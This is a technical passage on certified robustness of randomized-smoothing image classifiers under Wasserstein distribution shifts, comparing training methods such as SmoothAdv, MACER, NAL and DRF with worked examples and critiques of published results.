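SmoothAdv lets each training image change by at most r, so, like standard adversarial training, it is DRO over a W∞ ball of radius r. Chu proves this equivalence for any loss, apart from a technicality about points exactly on the edge of the ball. SmoothAdv's loss is the negative logarithm of the averaged probability, and a gradient attack approximates its maximum.

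In a W∞ ball of radius ρ around the test set, the adversary can change the prediction only on images whose certified radius R_i is below ρ, so certified accuracy is the share of images with R_i ≥ ρ. Papers on randomised smoothing already report this number, so their usual table of certified accuracy against per-point radius is also a distributional certificate for W∞ shifts of the test set.

W2 needs only a small change to the sorting. Each radius enters as its square, and the total may not exceed ρ². These are the certified shift radii for the five images:

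| Accuracy floor | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| 40% | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.220 | 0.318 | 0.90 |

At a floor of 60%, the same classifier gets a shift radius of 0.35 if the adversary cannot pool its budget, but only 0.03 if it can. The gap is also large when real networks are attacked. Le and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network that had 52.9% accuracy on unaltered images, using a radius of 4/255 and measuring each image's change at its most altered pixel. Accuracy fell to 25.3% under W∞, 2.7% under W2 and zero under W1. A W1 guarantee is therefore hard to achieve, and a network trained with SmoothAdv at attack radius r has not been trained against a W1 ball of radius r.

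### The average certified radius as a budget

The W1 certificate can be read straight off the ordinary curve. Let A(r) be the share of images with a certified radius of at least r. Then

$$\rho(a)=\int_0^\infty \max\{A(r)-a,\,0\}\,dr$$

This is the area under the usual certified accuracy curve and above a horizontal line at the floor. For the five images and a floor of 50%, the curve is 30 points above the line up to r = 0.15 and 10 points above it from r = 0.15 to r = 0.35, so the area is 0.045 + 0.020 = 0.065.

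Lowering the floor to zero leaves the whole area under the curve, which is the average certified radius (ACR). The ACR is the W1 shift radius at which the sorting certificate reaches zero, because flipping every image requires an average shift of exactly the mean radius. For the five images, that is 0.40.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, use the W2 counterpart of this budget as a unit of length. They measure shifts between a network's internal representations of images, which can have completely different scales in different networks. To compare networks, they move the representation of each image to the closest misclassified point, measure the W2 distance between the old and new distributions, and divide all other distances by it. For every network, some distribution at a normalised distance of 1 then has zero accuracy.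 They search for the misclassified points with an attack, so their unit may be too long, whereas ACR can only be too short.

Reading ACR as a budget also explains why Sun and colleagues find it misleading. ACR measures how far a distribution has to shift before a classifier is wrong about everything, and hardly anybody cares about that distance. Their example is a classifier that always predicts the same class, on data split evenly between two classes. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, its radius is 3.8 on half the images and zero on the rest, so its ACR is 1.9. A classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly has an ACR of only about 1.27. But at an accuracy floor of 50%, the constant classifier has a certified shift radius of zero and the other has 0.63. The constant classifier has the larger radius only for floors below about 25%.

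Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A across images instead of ACR. At a fixed σ, that distribution determines the sorted radii and therefore the certificate at every floor. They also found that, compared with Gaussian training, the training methods they tested did better on easy images but lowered p_A on hard ones. In a W1 ball, the drop on hard images hurts the certificate because the adversary flips those images first.

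Ho-Nguyen and Wright list averaging the distance to misclassification among older models for training robust classifiers. They say that people seldom use it, citing a result that fewer misclassifications tend to go with a smaller average distance.

### The dual price and MACER's hinge

The duality theorem leads to the same certificate without any sorting. As in the four-point example, flipping a correctly classified image gains the adversary 1 and costs γR, so the penalty for the image is max(0, 1 − γR). This is also right for a misclassified image, where R = 0 and the penalty is 1. The bound is

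$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\gamma R_i)\Big\}$$

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* derives this form, with exact distances, for the worst-case probability of landing in any closed set. At the optimal γ, the adversary moves every point whose distance to the set is less than 1/γ and leaves every point that is farther away. So 1/γ is the radius of the *marginal image*, the image at which the adversary's budget runs out. The threshold in Kumar and colleagues' attack on an undefended network plays the same role, and they varied it to trace out the curve.

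For the five images at ρ = 0.16, the budget runs out on the image with radius 0.60, so γ = 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67. The penalties are 1, 0.75, 0.42, 0 and 0, which average 0.43. Adding γρ = 0.27 gives a worst-case error of 70%. Sorting the radii gives the same answer, since 0.16 is halfway between the budgets where certified accuracy is 40% and 20%, which makes it 30%.

Unlike WRM's certificate, this one has no concavity threshold, because computing the penalty max(0, 1 − γR) requires no search. Every γ gives a valid bound, and a poor choice of γ only loosens the bound.

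MACER's robustness term is nearly identical to this penalty. For a correctly classified image it is proportional to max(0, m − R), where m is a target radius beyond which the charge stops. Dividing by m gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\max(0,\,m-R)=\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{R}{m}\Big)$$

which is the DRO penalty at the price γ = 1/m. The factor m affects only the weight of the term against cross-entropy, which λ controls anyway. In terms of the hinge threshold h that Zhai and colleagues use, m = hσ/2. With σ = 0.25 and their setting of h = 8, both the target radius and the price are 1.

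In DRO terms, a penalty of 1 per unit of shift means that MACER trains for the shift radius at which certified accuracy reaches zero. CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so no image reaches the target of 1. The adversary therefore gains by flipping every image, which takes a budget equal to the ACR. For the five images, the bound at this penalty guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.40 − ρ. At ρ = 0 that is 40%, although the classifier gets 80% right, and the bound equals the true certificate only at ρ = 0.40, where both are zero. With h = 8 the same holds at any other σ, because the target and CERTIFY's limit are both proportional to σ.

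DRO would instead tune the Lagrange multiplier to the shift radius of interest. For a floor of 50%, the marginal image is the one with the median radius, so m should be about 0.35 in the example, and it should change as training changes the radii. Mehra and colleagues tune their multiplier, γ, in this way for a certificate that bounds the loss in a W2 ball. After each batch, their algorithm raises γ if the perturbations exceed the budget and lowers it if they fall below it. Sinha and colleagues keep γ fixed, as MACER does with m.

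Experiments by Zhai and colleagues are consistent with this reading of the threshold. Lowering h, which amounts to raising the price, reduced certified accuracy at large radii, and raising h improved it, although λ had a stronger effect. They did not measure accuracy under W1 shifts, so it is still a guess that a threshold near the median radius would extend the W1 range at a floor of 50%.

The two penalties match only on correctly classified images. DRO gives every misclassified image a penalty of 1, however wrong it is, so the penalty has zero gradient there and can't help training correct the error. In MACER, only cross-entropy corrects these images, and a practical DRO method would need a similar term. MACER's robustness penalty also jumps at the decision boundary. With λ = 12 and m = 1, it is nearly 12 for an image that is barely classified correctly and zero for one that is barely misclassified.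 The jump doesn't affect gradient descent, which uses only the slope on either side.

### Predictions from a single noisy copy

The sorting certificate covers the smoothed classifier that takes a majority vote. The certificate of Kumar and colleagues covers a classifier that labels one noisy copy of each image. The parallel with per-point radii does not hold for their certificate, because its bound depends only on the average share of copies labeled correctly, not on how that share varies from image to image.

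Per-point information can repair this. If the base model labels a share p of an image's noisy copies correctly, moving the image by r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, so the share of correct copies stays at or above

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is the argument behind the certified radius, without the final step of finding when the share drops to one half. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that such a bound depends on the network only through p.

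At σ = 0.25, moving an image by 0.25 can lower a share of 99% to 91%, and a share of 69% to 31%. The second drop, of 38 points, is the largest that any p allows at this distance, and it equals ψ(0.25). Because ψ gives the largest possible drop at every distance, using it amounts to assuming that every image has the most vulnerable p. A certificate built from the actual shares can therefore never be worse than one built from ψ.

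Such a certificate has to let the adversary divide its budget unevenly, and the dual handles this as before:

$$\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{r\ge0}\Big[1-\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\frac r\sigma\Big)-\gamma r\Big]\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is over a single number r, so a computer can find it by trying a fine grid of values. In the running example, the four certified radii correspond to shares of 72.6%, 91.9%, 99.2% and 99.98%. If the misclassified image has a share of 30%, the average of the five shares is 78.7%. The table compares the three certificates, in percent.

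| ρ | Majority vote, sorted radii | Single copy, per-point bound | Single copy, ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| 0.10 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
| 0.22 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 44.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 21.1 |

Using the shares adds only 1.6 points at ρ = 0.10 but 11 points at ρ = 0.40, where the adversary would have to move even the most confidently classified images to do as much damage as ψ assumes. At that radius, attacking the last image, whose share is 99.98%, would still require too much movement. Training that makes predictions more confident therefore improves the certificate again, even when it leaves the average share unchanged.

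The two single-copy columns also fall much more slowly than the majority-vote column, which counts an image as entirely wrong whenever the adversary pushes its share of correct votes below one half. A majority vote is usually more accurate on the original data, however, so which classifier is preferable depends on the numbers.

The better single-copy certificate takes more computation because it requires a lower limit on each image's own share. To get that limit, the developer has to run thousands of noisy copies of every test image, as CERTIFY does.

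### Labels, samples and wrong radii

A certified radius guarantees that a prediction stays the same, but not that the correct label does, which is why all the certificates above assume an infinite cost for changing a label. If that cost is instead a finite κ, the adversary can create an error by moving the image or changing its label, whichever has the lower cost. Sorting then works as before, with every radius above κ replaced by κ. With κ = 0.3, the five radii become 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and certified accuracy reaches zero at 0.21 instead of 0.40. Training cannot raise the certified shift radius at an accuracy floor a above (1 − a)κ, however robust the network is.

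The ball is also centred on the test images, not on the distribution that produced them. The certificate therefore holds for every alteration of that test set within the budget, but it does not establish that a new sample from the same source lies inside the ball.

Finally, CERTIFY estimates each radius by sampling, and each estimate has a chance of up to 0.1% of being too large. Among 10,000 test images, that allows ten wrong radii on average, and the chance of more than 21 is below 0.1%. At worst, the adversary can flip an image with a wrong radius without using any of its budget, so subtracting 0.21 percentage points from the whole curve makes the certificate valid with 99.9% confidence. Alternatively, the developer can demand an error probability of one in ten million for each image, which makes all 10,000 radii correct with the same confidence but slightly smaller. The largest radius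 that CERTIFY can report with 100,000 copies drops from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

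## Training smoothed classifiers against a Wasserstein ball

Sorting the certified radii gives any smoothed classifier a W1 certificate, regardless of how it was trained. Two methods train the smoothed classifier against a Wasserstein ball. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced noisy adversarial learning (NAL), which adds Gaussian noise to WRM. *DRF* ("distributional robustness framework"; Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2024) replaces SmoothAdv's fixed attack radius with a dual variable.

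### Noise makes the loss smooth

The objective in WRM's inner search has a single peak only if the penalty γ is large relative to the smoothness constant of the loss, and for ReLU networks this constant is generally not finite. Averaging the loss over noisy copies of x, which gives ℓ̂(θ; x), removes this obstacle. Yang and colleagues prove that if the loss always lies between 0 and M, the gradient of ℓ̂ changes by at most 2M/σ² when the image moves by one unit, for any network.

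The reason is that the curvature of ℓ̂ in any direction equals

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(\theta;x+\eta)\,(w^2-1)\big]$$

where w is the noise in that direction, in units of σ. The loss never exceeds M, and the absolute value of w² − 1 averages 0.97, so the curvature stays below M/σ². That is half the stated limit. (The printed proof loses a factor equal to the number of pixel values in one step, but the result is correct.)

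With squared distance as the transport cost, the inner problem is then strongly concave for any γ of at least 2M/σ², whether or not the network uses ReLUs. This is an improvement over WRM, which needed smooth activations. On CIFAR-10, a ReLU network trained with NAL kept 65% accuracy under attacks of length 1, compared with 55% for the same architecture with ELUs.

For M = 1 and σ = 0.1, that penalty γ is 200, far above the values between 0.25 and 5 that Yang and colleagues used in training. They also used cross-entropy, which has no upper limit M unless the developer caps it.

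Setting γ to 200 would barely let the adversary move the images. Averaging over noise limits the slope of ℓ̂ to 0.4M/σ. At the maximum of the inner problem, this slope equals that of the penalty, which is 2γ times the distance moved, so at γ = 2M/σ² no image can move further than 0.1σ, whatever the value of M. For σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.01, whereas the CIFAR-10 perturbations at γ = 1.5 had a root-mean-square length of 0.92. The smallest γ at which noise alone guarantees concavity for every bounded loss is about 0.24M/σ², and even that keeps each image within 0.8σ of its starting point. A trained network may well be smoother than this worst case, but concavity at larger distances then depends on the network and has to be verified.

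### The surrogate and the algorithm

NAL minimises the average over the training set of

$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x_0)=\sup_x\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\ell(\theta;x+\eta)-\gamma\|x+\eta-x_0\|_2^2\big]$$

This is WRM's penalised loss, except that the transport cost is measured from the original image to the noisy altered image. The algorithm does the following for each training image x₀.

1. Start at x₀ and draw several noise vectors (four by default).
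2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each noisy copy, average these gradients, subtract the gradient of the penalty, and move the image in the resulting direction. Repeat with fresh noise, again four times by default.
3. Add noise to the altered image and update the network on the noisy copies, with the original label.

The attack doesn't project the image back into a ball, because the penalty limits how far the image moves. It averages the losses over the noisy copies, whereas SmoothAdv's attack averages the probabilities. Computing the loss before averaging is right for a guarantee about the average loss, because the quantity to bound is the loss on a single noisy copy.

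### Does smoothing tighten the certificate?

Yang and colleagues claim that smoothing gives a tighter certificate than WRM's. Their theorem compares the highest average loss over all distributions within radius ρ of the data with the highest over only those that consist of images plus Gaussian noise. The second can't exceed the first, because it is taken over a subset of the same distributions.

But the noise itself uses up radius. If the data consist of a single image x₀ with d pixel values, the cost of moving it to x and then adding noise is

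$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\|x+\eta-x_0\|_2^2=\|x-x_0\|_2^2+d\sigma^2$$

If ρ is below dσ², no noisy distribution lies in the ball, and the theorem compares WRM's worst case with the maximum over an empty set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with intensities scaled from 0 to 1 and noise of σ = 0.1, dσ² is 30.7.

A large training set barely lowers the transport cost. A noisy copy might land closer to a different training image than to its original, but with n images this lowers the cost by at most 2σ² log n, which is 0.22 for 50,000 images. The reduction could be larger for a continuous distribution, which may already have as much spread as the noise adds, but training and testing both use finite samples. Yang and colleagues report a perturbation range of 0.92 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to ρ = 0.85. Their formula for ρ includes the noise and would give more than 30, so the reported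 figure must leave the noise out.

The certificate appears tighter because the noise uses part of the budget ρ, as the linear loss from earlier shows. With a slope of 3 and ρ = 4, the worst-case loss rises by 6. For one data point with one coordinate, adding noise with σ = 1 uses 1 of the 4 units. The adversary has 3 left, so the loss rises by 3√3 ≈ 5.2. But averaging a straight line over noise gives back the same line, so if the data shift by ρ = 4 before the classifier adds its noise, the loss still rises by 6.

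For a user, the shift does come first and the noise second. The bound that covers this case is WRM's certificate applied to the averaged loss:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(\hat P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat\ell(\theta;x)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_x\big\{\hat\ell(\theta;x)-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2\big\}$$

It is the same bound as theirs, evaluated at a radius larger by dσ². It is not guaranteed to be lower than the base classifier's. If a network was not trained on noise, its loss on noisy copies may be high even without an attack. Yang and colleagues' own MNIST experiment is consistent with this. Adding noise only at prediction time gave almost no protection, and they conclude that smoothing helps only when the base classifier is already robust.

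### NAL's results

Yang and colleagues compared NAL with five other training methods, mainly by attacking the trained networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between the predictions for an image and its altered copy. Stability training does the same with noisy copies. The table gives accuracies in percent, with an attack radius of about 0.92.

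| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, unaltered | Tiny ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 91.9 | 0.9 | 63.7 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian | 88.5 | 23.0 | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| Stability | 86.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 | 22.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 80.1 | 48.7 | 56.6 | 33.0 |
| TRADES | 79.5 | 50.4 | 56.7 | 34.9 |
| NAL | 85.4 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 |

On MNIST the methods were nearly tied, with NAL at 98.29% under attack and SmoothAdv at 98.26%.

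The lead on the two harder data sets is enormous, and I-beam-sized leads of this kind usually deserve a second look.

Several details suggest that the attack was too weak to measure it. The network with standard adversarial training fell to 0.9%, which is very low for a network trained against this type of attack. An NAL network trained with γ = 0.25 lost only four points, from 80.2% to 76.2%, under attacks of length 1.53. Two of the paper's tables also report CIFAR-10 networks with four attack steps and four noise samples. At an attack radius of 1, one network has 65% accuracy and the other has 39%. For the network with 39%, Yang and colleagues kept the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered images. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 changed NAL's CIFAR-10 figure by only 0.2 points, but extra steps do little if the gradients point in unhelpful directions.

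NAL did not have the same lead in certified accuracy. When Yang and colleagues ran Cohen's procedure on the networks, NAL came close to SmoothAdv on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, it did about as well as stability training or slightly worse, which they attribute to a poor choice of γ. With σ = 0.1, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 0.38, so no certificate reaches the attack radius at which NAL did well.

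They also plotted their upper bound on the loss for MNIST, as Sinha and colleagues had done for WRM, and the bound was close to the worst loss they could find. Gradient ascent may miss the maximum, so the plot has the same weakness as WRM's certificate does when the penalty for moving the data is small.

### DRF: a price in place of a fixed radius

DRF starts from two existing ways to train smoothed classifiers, SmoothAdv and consistency training. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, proposed the latter as an extra term for other training methods. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the loss at an altered image x′ is

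$$-\log F_y(x'+\eta)+a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x')\,\|\,F(x'+\eta)\big)+b\,H\big(\hat F(x')\big)$$

where F gives the network's class probabilities, F̂ is their average over the noise, and a and b are weights. The KL divergence penalises noisy copies whose probabilities differ from the average. For example, if there are two classes and two noisy copies give the true label 0.9 and 0.5, the KL term averages 0.12, and it is zero if both give 0.7. The entropy H is lowest when the averaged prediction is confident, so together the last two terms favour predictions that are both steady and sure.

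Wang and colleagues prove a duality theorem for losses averaged over noise and use it to present both methods as special cases of DRO. When the transport cost is zero up to the attack radius r and infinite beyond it, the ambiguity set is the W∞ ball that SmoothAdv already trains against, and the same holds for the consistency loss. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) describe how earlier work had treated standard adversarial training and TRADES similarly, with a loss that may depend on both the original and the altered image.

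The DRF algorithm uses a different cost, the ordinary distance between images. In the notation used here (Wang and colleagues write λ for the price and ε for the shift radius), its objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\;\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\eta[L_\theta(x',y,\eta)]-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

where L is the SmoothAdv or consistency loss. This is DRO over a W1 ball, and SmoothAdv with a fixed radius is not a special case of it. The adversary can leave some images where they are and push others well beyond r.

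Each training step alters the images by gradient ascent on the penalised loss, clips them to valid pixel values, and updates the network on noisy copies. It then updates the price. The derivative of the objective with respect to γ is ρ minus the average distance that the images moved, so gradient descent gives

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\zeta\Big(\rho-\frac1\kappa\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa}\|x'_i-x_i\|_2\Big)$$

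with a learning rate ζ and κ altered images. If the images moved too little, the price falls and the next attack is stronger. With ρ = 1, an average move of 0.6 and ζ = 0.02, the price drops by 0.008. WRM and NAL leave the developer to find the price for a given radius by trial and error, so this is a practical improvement.

The printed pseudocode does not quite match the objective. Under the objective, one step should move the altered image towards the original by an amount proportional to γ. The pseudocode instead subtracts a single number, γ times the distance between the two images, from every pixel.

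Because DRF uses unsquared distance, it also lacks the concavity that WRM and NAL rely on. The penalty grows at a constant rate as an image moves away, so it adds no curvature in that direction. If the loss curves upwards there, the penalized loss does too, however heavily the distance is weighted. DRF therefore has no counterpart to WRM's certificate on the loss, and Wang and colleagues certify their networks with CERTIFY instead.

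### DRF on MNIST

The largest gains came at the highest noise level, σ = 1. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at four per-point radii, on the full test set of 10,000 digits. SmoothMix trains on blends of images to discourage overconfident predictions.

| Training | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 96.3 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 5.8 | 1.620 |
| MACER | 91.6 | 71.3 | 38.4 | 11.5 | 1.593 |
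| SmoothMix | 95.6 | 80.6 | 43.1 | 13.7 | 1.786 |
| SmoothAdv | 95.7 | 80.8 | 43.2 | 12.0 | 1.776 |
| SmoothAdv with DRF | 95.6 | 80.7 | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.788 |
| Consistency | 94.2 | 79.0 | 45.4 | 19.4 | 1.818 |
| Consistency with DRF | 94.1 | 78.9 | 45.7 | 20.0 | 1.824 |

For SmoothAdv, DRF raised the ACR by 0.7%, from 1.776 to 1.788. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.75 rose from 12.0% to 13.8%, a gain of 180 digits, which is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test digits. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 95.7% to 95.6%. DRF raised each method's ACR by 0.005 at σ = 0.5 and by 0.001 at σ = 0.25.

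These are small gains on an easy data set, though Wang and colleagues call the improvement substantial. Switching from SmoothAdv to consistency training added 0.042 to the ACR at σ = 1, more than three times what DRF added. SmoothMix nearly matched SmoothAdv with DRF at every radius in the table. The comparison also uses only one SmoothAdv configuration, taken from earlier work. Like adding DRF, raising SmoothAdv's attack radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images and raises it at large radii, so a fair test would vary that radius too.

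The initial penalty weight had a much larger effect than DRF. Wang and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 4 with SmoothAdv at σ = 1, averaging over five runs. A higher initial weight improved accuracy on unaltered digits but reduced certified accuracy at large radii, and the ACR fell from roughly 1.82 to 1.74 across the range. They chose 1.0 as a compromise. The weight's learning rate and the number of altered images used to update the weight made little difference.

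This sensitivity is odd because the algorithm is supposed to learn the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose ρ = 1 and no image moves. With ζ = 0.02, a multiplier of 4 would fall to zero in 200 updates, fewer than the 234 in one pass through MNIST with batches of 256. The starting value should therefore stop mattering early in the 90 passes of training, and ρ should then set the strength of the attack. Either the multiplier did not settle as the update implies, or the step that alters the images differed from the stated objective, as it does in the pseudocode.

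Wang and colleagues also measured how confidently the networks classify noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1, using the gap between the log-probabilities of the true label and its closest rival on correctly classified copies only. SmoothAdv produced a long tail of very large gaps, while consistency training produced small, similar gaps. DRF shortened the tail for SmoothAdv and spread out the gaps for consistency training. This fits their account of DRF as a moderating influence, although a large gap on one noisy copy does not by itself mean a large certified radius.

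### The same networks under a W1 shift

DRF's reported scores, ACR and certified accuracy at a fixed radius, are all based on per-point radii. They cover attacks that treat each image separately, and neither gives accuracy over the W1 ball that DRF trains against. Computing Kumar and colleagues' certificate would require the average accuracy on single noisy copies, which DRF's results also omit.

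The published table is detailed enough for a rough conversion, because the W1 shift radius at a given floor is the area between the certified accuracy curve and that floor. Joining the tabulated points at σ = 1 with straight lines gives these certified shift radii:

| Accuracy floor | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with DRF | Consistency | Consistency with DRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
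| 80% | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.21 |

Adding DRF to SmoothAdv enlarges the certified shift radius only at an accuracy floor of 20%, which few users would accept from a digit classifier. At a floor of 50%, the radius is unchanged. At 80% and 90%, DRF makes the radius slightly smaller, and plain Gaussian training beats every other method in the table.

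This happens because DRF improves on digits with radii above about 1.5 and does slightly worse on digits with radii below 1. When the floor is high, a W1 adversary uses its whole budget on those low-radius digits. Sun and colleagues' criticism that ACR rewards progress on easy images applies here.

The noise level matters far more than the choice between these methods. At σ = 0.5 and a floor of 90%, SmoothAdv has a certified shift radius of 0.071, four times its radius at σ = 1, and DRF has a radius of 0.072.

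Developers can also measure certified radii on shifted data. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced CAT-RS, did this with corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Under motion blur, the ACR was 0.335 for Gaussian training, 0.451 for SmoothAdv, 0.458 for consistency training and 0.481 for CAT-RS. The results may not hold for other corruptions, but the experiments tested the classifiers on a shifted distribution, which DRF's MNIST experiments did not.

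### DRO training since 2025

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a deep classifier with Wasserstein DRO and report its certified accuracy curve. Recent work has covered the training and the certificates separately.

The strongest training results come from Bai and colleagues, who fine-tuned five RobustBench networks against a W2 ball of radius 8/255, measuring each image's change by its most altered pixel. Their method does not use the dual variable. Before attacking a batch of images, they use a random tenth of the training set to estimate how steep the loss is across the whole set, and they give the batch a larger budget if its own loss is steeper than that. The attack's loss is flat on images the network already misclassifies, so the attack uses none of the budget on them. They train the network with cross-entropy instead, because a flat loss would not help correct those images.

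After at most 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy under W2 attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 points across all five networks, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1 to 3.6 points. Under W∞ attack, the two networks that had seen only CIFAR-10 gained 2 to 3 points, while the three pre-trained on extra or synthetic images lost 1.4 to 3.1. These improvements are much larger than DRF's, and they are against the threat the training was designed for. But accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

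Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, come closer to a guarantee. They found that DRO training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test data starts to fall partway through training. Their remedy lets the adversary first move the data within a Wasserstein ball and then reweight them within a KL budget. The reweighting accounts for the training set being a finite sample. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting training loss is at least as large as the average loss on new data under attack. The theorem bounds loss, not accuracy, and the training loss in it is a maximum over distributions, which a gradient attack can only approach from below.

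The certificates in Chu and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* bound the worst-case loss of a given model, but neither work proposes using DRO to train that model.

The closest work to a combination is outside classification. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) estimates regions that should contain the future states of a moving system, and allows each sampled trajectory to deviate by up to a radius R. Its guarantee extends to a W1 ball of radius ρ, but is weakened by an extra term that depends on ρ/R. A term like this is natural because, if the average move is at most ρ, at most a fraction ρ/R of the probability mass can move further than R.

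The same argument works for a smoothed classifier. If a share A(R) of test images has a certified radius of at least R, accuracy under the shift is at least A(R) − ρ/R. For the MNIST network trained with SmoothAdv and DRF, setting R = 1 gives a guaranteed accuracy of 70.7% at ρ = 0.1. Sorting all the radii instead raises the guarantee to nearly 80%.

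## The trade between a wider certified range and higher accuracy near the training data

On MNIST, DRF slightly enlarged the certified shift radius at a 20% accuracy floor and slightly shrank it at 80% and 90%. Any method that trains against a larger ball should produce the same pattern if the training works as intended.

### Why the curves cross

Write V(θ, ρ) for the worst average loss of model θ in a ball of radius ρ. Suppose θ₁ minimises this loss at radius ρ₁ and θ₂ minimises it at a larger radius ρ₂. Each model then does at least as well as the other at its own radius:

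$$V(\theta_1,\rho_1)\le V(\theta_2,\rho_1),\qquad V(\theta_2,\rho_2)\le V(\theta_1,\rho_2)$$

Unless the models tie at one of the two radii, their loss curves cross between them. Adding the inequalities also shows that the loss rises no more for θ₂ than for θ₁ between ρ₁ and ρ₂. So the model trained at the larger radius has a higher loss at ρ₁ but a flatter curve from ρ₁ to ρ₂.

The same holds for a lower dual price, since the dual price is the slope of the worst-case curve and falls as the radius grows. More smoothing noise has a similar effect because it hides detail, which lowers accuracy at radius zero, and limits how fast predictions can change. In the earlier example, doubling σ lowered average accuracy from 75% to 65% and halved the steepness of the certificate. The argument about V assumes exact minimisation over a single family of models. Training a deep network only approximates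 this, so one network can beat another at every radius simply because its training went better.

Linear regression allows an exact calculation. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, derive the worst squared error of a linear model with coefficients θ in a W2 ball (they write ε for ρ):

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-x^\top\theta)^2\big]=\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(y-x^\top\theta)^2]}+\rho\,\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2$$

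When a single input x has variance 1 and y is x plus independent noise of variance 1, ordinary training finds a coefficient of 1. Training at ρ = 0.5 finds a coefficient of about 0.42, which makes the predictions less accurate but less sensitive to changes in x.

| Shift radius | Worst squared error, coefficient 1 | Worst squared error, coefficient 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
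| 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.49 |

The curves cross at a radius of about 0.27. At training radii of 0.71 or more, the best coefficient is zero, so the model's output does not depend on its input and its error is 2 however far the data shift.

Large image classifiers show much the same trade-off. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input, so the gap between the top two scores gives each image a certified radius without random noise. They trained one two-billion-parameter design on ImageNet for two test radii, with the maximum training radius set to 1.5 times the test radius each time. The network trained for a test radius of 0.14 classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 41.0% for the network trained for a test radius of 1.

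### The CIFAR-10 classifiers at two accuracy floors

The earlier comparison of Gaussian training, SmoothAdv and MACER at σ = 0.5 used per-point radii. Sorting those radii turns it into a comparison under W1 shifts. Zhai and colleagues report certified accuracy only at radii spaced 0.25 apart, so the radius of an individual image is unknown. Rounding each radius down to a multiple of 0.25 keeps the certificate valid. A radius between 0.25 and 0.50 counts as 0.25, and one below 0.25 counts as zero.

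The Gaussian-trained network classifies 65% of the images correctly. Of these, 11 percentage points have radii that count as zero, so the adversary can flip them without using any of the budget, which lowers accuracy to 54%. To reach a floor of 45%, the adversary must flip 9 more points at 0.25 each, which uses 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 of the budget. The table gives the percentage points flipped at each radius, with the budget used in brackets.

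| | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at radius 0 | 65 | 50 | 66 |
| Flipped at radius 0 | 11 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Flipped at 0.25 | 9 (0.0225) | 1 (0.0025) | 7 (0.0175) |
| Flipped at 0.50 | | | 7 (0.0350) |
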